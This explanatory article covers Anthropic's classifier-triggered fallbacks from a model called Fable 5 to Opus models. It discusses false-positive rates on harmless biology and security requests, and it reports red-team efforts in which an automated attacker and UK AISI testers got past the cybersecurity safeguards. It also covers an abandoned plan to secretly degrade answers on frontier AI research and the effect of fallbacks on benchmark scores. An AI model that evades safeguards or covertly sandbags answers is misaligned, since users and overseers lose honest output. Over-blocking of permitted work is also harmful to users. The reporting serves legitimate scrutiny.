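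At launch, Opus 4.8 handled every fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and its companion page on Opus 5 describe a later, more complicated arrangement. The table shows the arrangement as of October 2026.

| Model chosen by the user | Cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier AI development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
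| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Opus 5.5 needs its own biology fallback because it is more capable than Opus 5. Any future model that improves enough will also need one, so the operator has to keep an older model available that is still useful and that it considers safe for the subject.

### How many harmless requests get caught

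Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions. This figure includes both correct and mistaken flags and counts whole sessions, which can contain many requests, so it is not a false positive rate. It also depends on what people use the model for, so a biology teacher might see a fallback in every session while a programmer might never see one.

Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted because any step can trigger a flag. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of being flagged, 22% of 50-step tasks would be interrupted. Some Terminal-Bench tasks may also involve security work that the classifiers are meant to catch.

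Understanding AI tried the protein question the day after the launch and reported the result in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A day later Fable 5 answered it normally. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the system card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. The protein question was harmless, but in one sense the classifier was working as intended when it flagged it, since the question was about biology and Anthropic had set out to block almost all biology.

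Ordinary refusal tests can miss this problem. The system card reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects when tested through the API without a system prompt. If Opus answers after a fallback, the user has not been refused, so the refusal rate can be low even with many unnecessary switches.

A wrong flag may also cost developers money. At launch, they paid nothing for a request that Anthropic blocked before any output. Anthropic now charges for such blocks on requests about biology, distillation or frontier AI development, to "disrupt coordinated attacks" on the safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a researcher would pay about $1 for a blocked request containing a 100,000-token biology document, and then pay for the Opus answer. Anthropic says that false positive rates are lowest in these three categories, but it gives no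 rates in its help pages. Blocks on cybersecurity requests are still free if they come before any output, and Anthropic tells users to expect many fallbacks even on routine security work.

### The August rewrite

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June and later restored it. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* says the suspension followed a US export-control directive. In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked internal and external experts to comment. They then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier.

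In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 should now answer questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. The change reached Claude's own apps and developer platform on 6 August and was due to reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services later. For a while, a question answered in Claude's app might have been blocked on another company's service.

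Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks and the new one causes 150. If the new one still catches every dangerous or dual-use request that the old one caught, at least 85% of the original flags were false alarms under Anthropic's current rules. But part of the drop could come from dangerous requests that now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Without both classifiers' catch rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better separating harmful requests from harmless ones and how much came from a looser boundary.

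### Are dangerous requests still caught?

There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without harmlessness training and allowed it up to 400 turns per task. When the safeguards blocked it, it could rewind the conversation and try again. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so the 5% may not all be serious failures.

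Outsiders made about 100,000 attempts in a public contest and found two methods that each worked on one task, but none that worked on most tasks. However, they could not use the API to automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, and they were attacking Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards and its own probe.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's final launch safeguards and got further. Within a few hours its testers had a method for extracting answers to single offensive questions, and about two days later they could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task done. When the model came out, they could not yet reliably extract complete long tasks.

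These tests measure how hard it is to evade the safeguards on purpose and give no false negative rate for live traffic. They also concern cybersecurity, so they can't supply what is missing from the August biology post.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, the new model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model is better at hacking, accepting more blocks on harmless requests near the boundary. It still reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and now allows users to search source code for vulnerabilities.

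### The plan to degrade answers in secret

According to the first version of the system card, Anthropic originally planned to have Fable 5 itself respond to requests about frontier AI development, but with interventions that made it less effective and were not visible to the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

The plan drew immediate criticism. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called it "appalling" and argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge is misaligned by definition. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the plan "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that academics could no longer trust their benchmark results or use the model for public-interest research.

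Anthropic argued that other developers might use Fable 5 to build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but this rule does little to stop the developers most willing to break it. The classifiers were supposed to catch only a narrow set of tasks, such as building the systems that train very large models, and leave most AI research alone. Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

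Anthropic ended the secrecy after about a day, announcing on the evening of 10 June that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would receive a reason. In a statement to WIRED, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, it apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

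Making the restriction visible didn't settle whether it is fair. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a laboratory worried about runaway progress should stop using its best model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. He has a point if the aim is to slow the whole field, because restricting outsiders leaves Anthropic free to advance. The restriction makes more sense as a way to keep the model from developers with weaker safeguards, though it also protects Anthropic from competition.

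### Refusal, visible fallback and silent degradation

| Response to a flag | Honest user, wrongly flagged | Misuser, rightly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gets no answer, but can rephrase or look elsewhere | Gets no help, and learns that this wording fails |
| Visible fallback | Gets a weaker answer and knows it | Gets the weaker model's help, and learns that this wording fails |
| Silent degradation | Gets a worse answer and may rely on it | Gets a worse answer and may not realise why |

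The argument for hiding the switch to a weaker model is that attackers can use every visible block as a cue to try another wording, as the automated attacker in Anthropic's tests did. But a determined misuser could detect the switch by giving the model problems with known answers, or by comparing its work with another model's. Honest users have no reason to run such checks. Secrecy also prevents the operator from learning about its mistakes, since people can't report a wrong flag that they never noticed.

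The choice between refusal and fallback depends on how much weaker the fallback model is in the subject. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working attack on the Firefox browser's code in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A fallback therefore removes most of what an attacker would gain from the stronger model, while a student who asks what protein is would probably notice no difference. Professionals with legitimate work in a blocked field lose the most, and a fallback model good enough for their work would also help attackers. Anthropic instead runs verification programmes that give approved security and biology organisations fewer restrictions.

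Falling back to a weaker model is a poor response when even that model's help would be dangerous. Opus has its own safeguards for such cases and may block the request again.

### Whose score is it?

Fallbacks also complicate independent testing, because a score for "Fable 5" may include answers from Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index and included the Opus answers in the score. Vals AI, another testing company, published results both with the fallback answers and with every refusal counted as a failure. Its overall index hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

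On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallbacks to Opus, ranking second, and 55.56% without them, ranking 94th. If Opus answered about 93% of the diverted questions correctly, the classifiers diverted about 40% of the test. The high combined score also shows that fallbacks lowered accuracy on these questions far less than refusals did.

The loss in performance was larger on harder tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical assignments, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those that involved Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the weaker model may not explain all of the difference. The evaluators say that about 35% of tasks were refused, but the combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted, so fallbacks may have been counted differently for the two figures.

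The combined score shows what the public can use, but measuring the model's underlying ability requires a test with the safeguards off. The UK AI Security Institute ran such tests on early versions of Mythos 5, but evaluators without special access could test only Fable 5. Both kinds of result also go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test using MMLU questions, opens by warning that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

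ARC Prize, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to submit its private questions to Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps all of the model's traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks and false positives.

### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI started testing a similar system in ChatGPT in September 2025, for conversations about sensitive and emotional subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system may switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In an October 2025 document, OpenAI says that it routes conversations showing signs of acute distress to models better suited to respond, including GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI's routing is meant to produce a more careful answer, whereas Anthropic's fallback is meant to withhold capability.

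ChatGPT switches models for one message at a time, so a wrong flag need not affect the rest of the conversation, whereas in Claude's apps the switch lasts until the user reverses it. But OpenAI disclosed less to users: ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, and The Decoder reported that users otherwise received no notice. Someone who had chosen a model for its manner could get a reply from another one without knowing why the tone had changed.

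These accounts don't show whether OpenAI's router reads activations. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card says that the general router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It learns from signals such as users switching models and which responses they prefer. Either a text classifier or an activation probe could detect the features of a conversation that the router uses.
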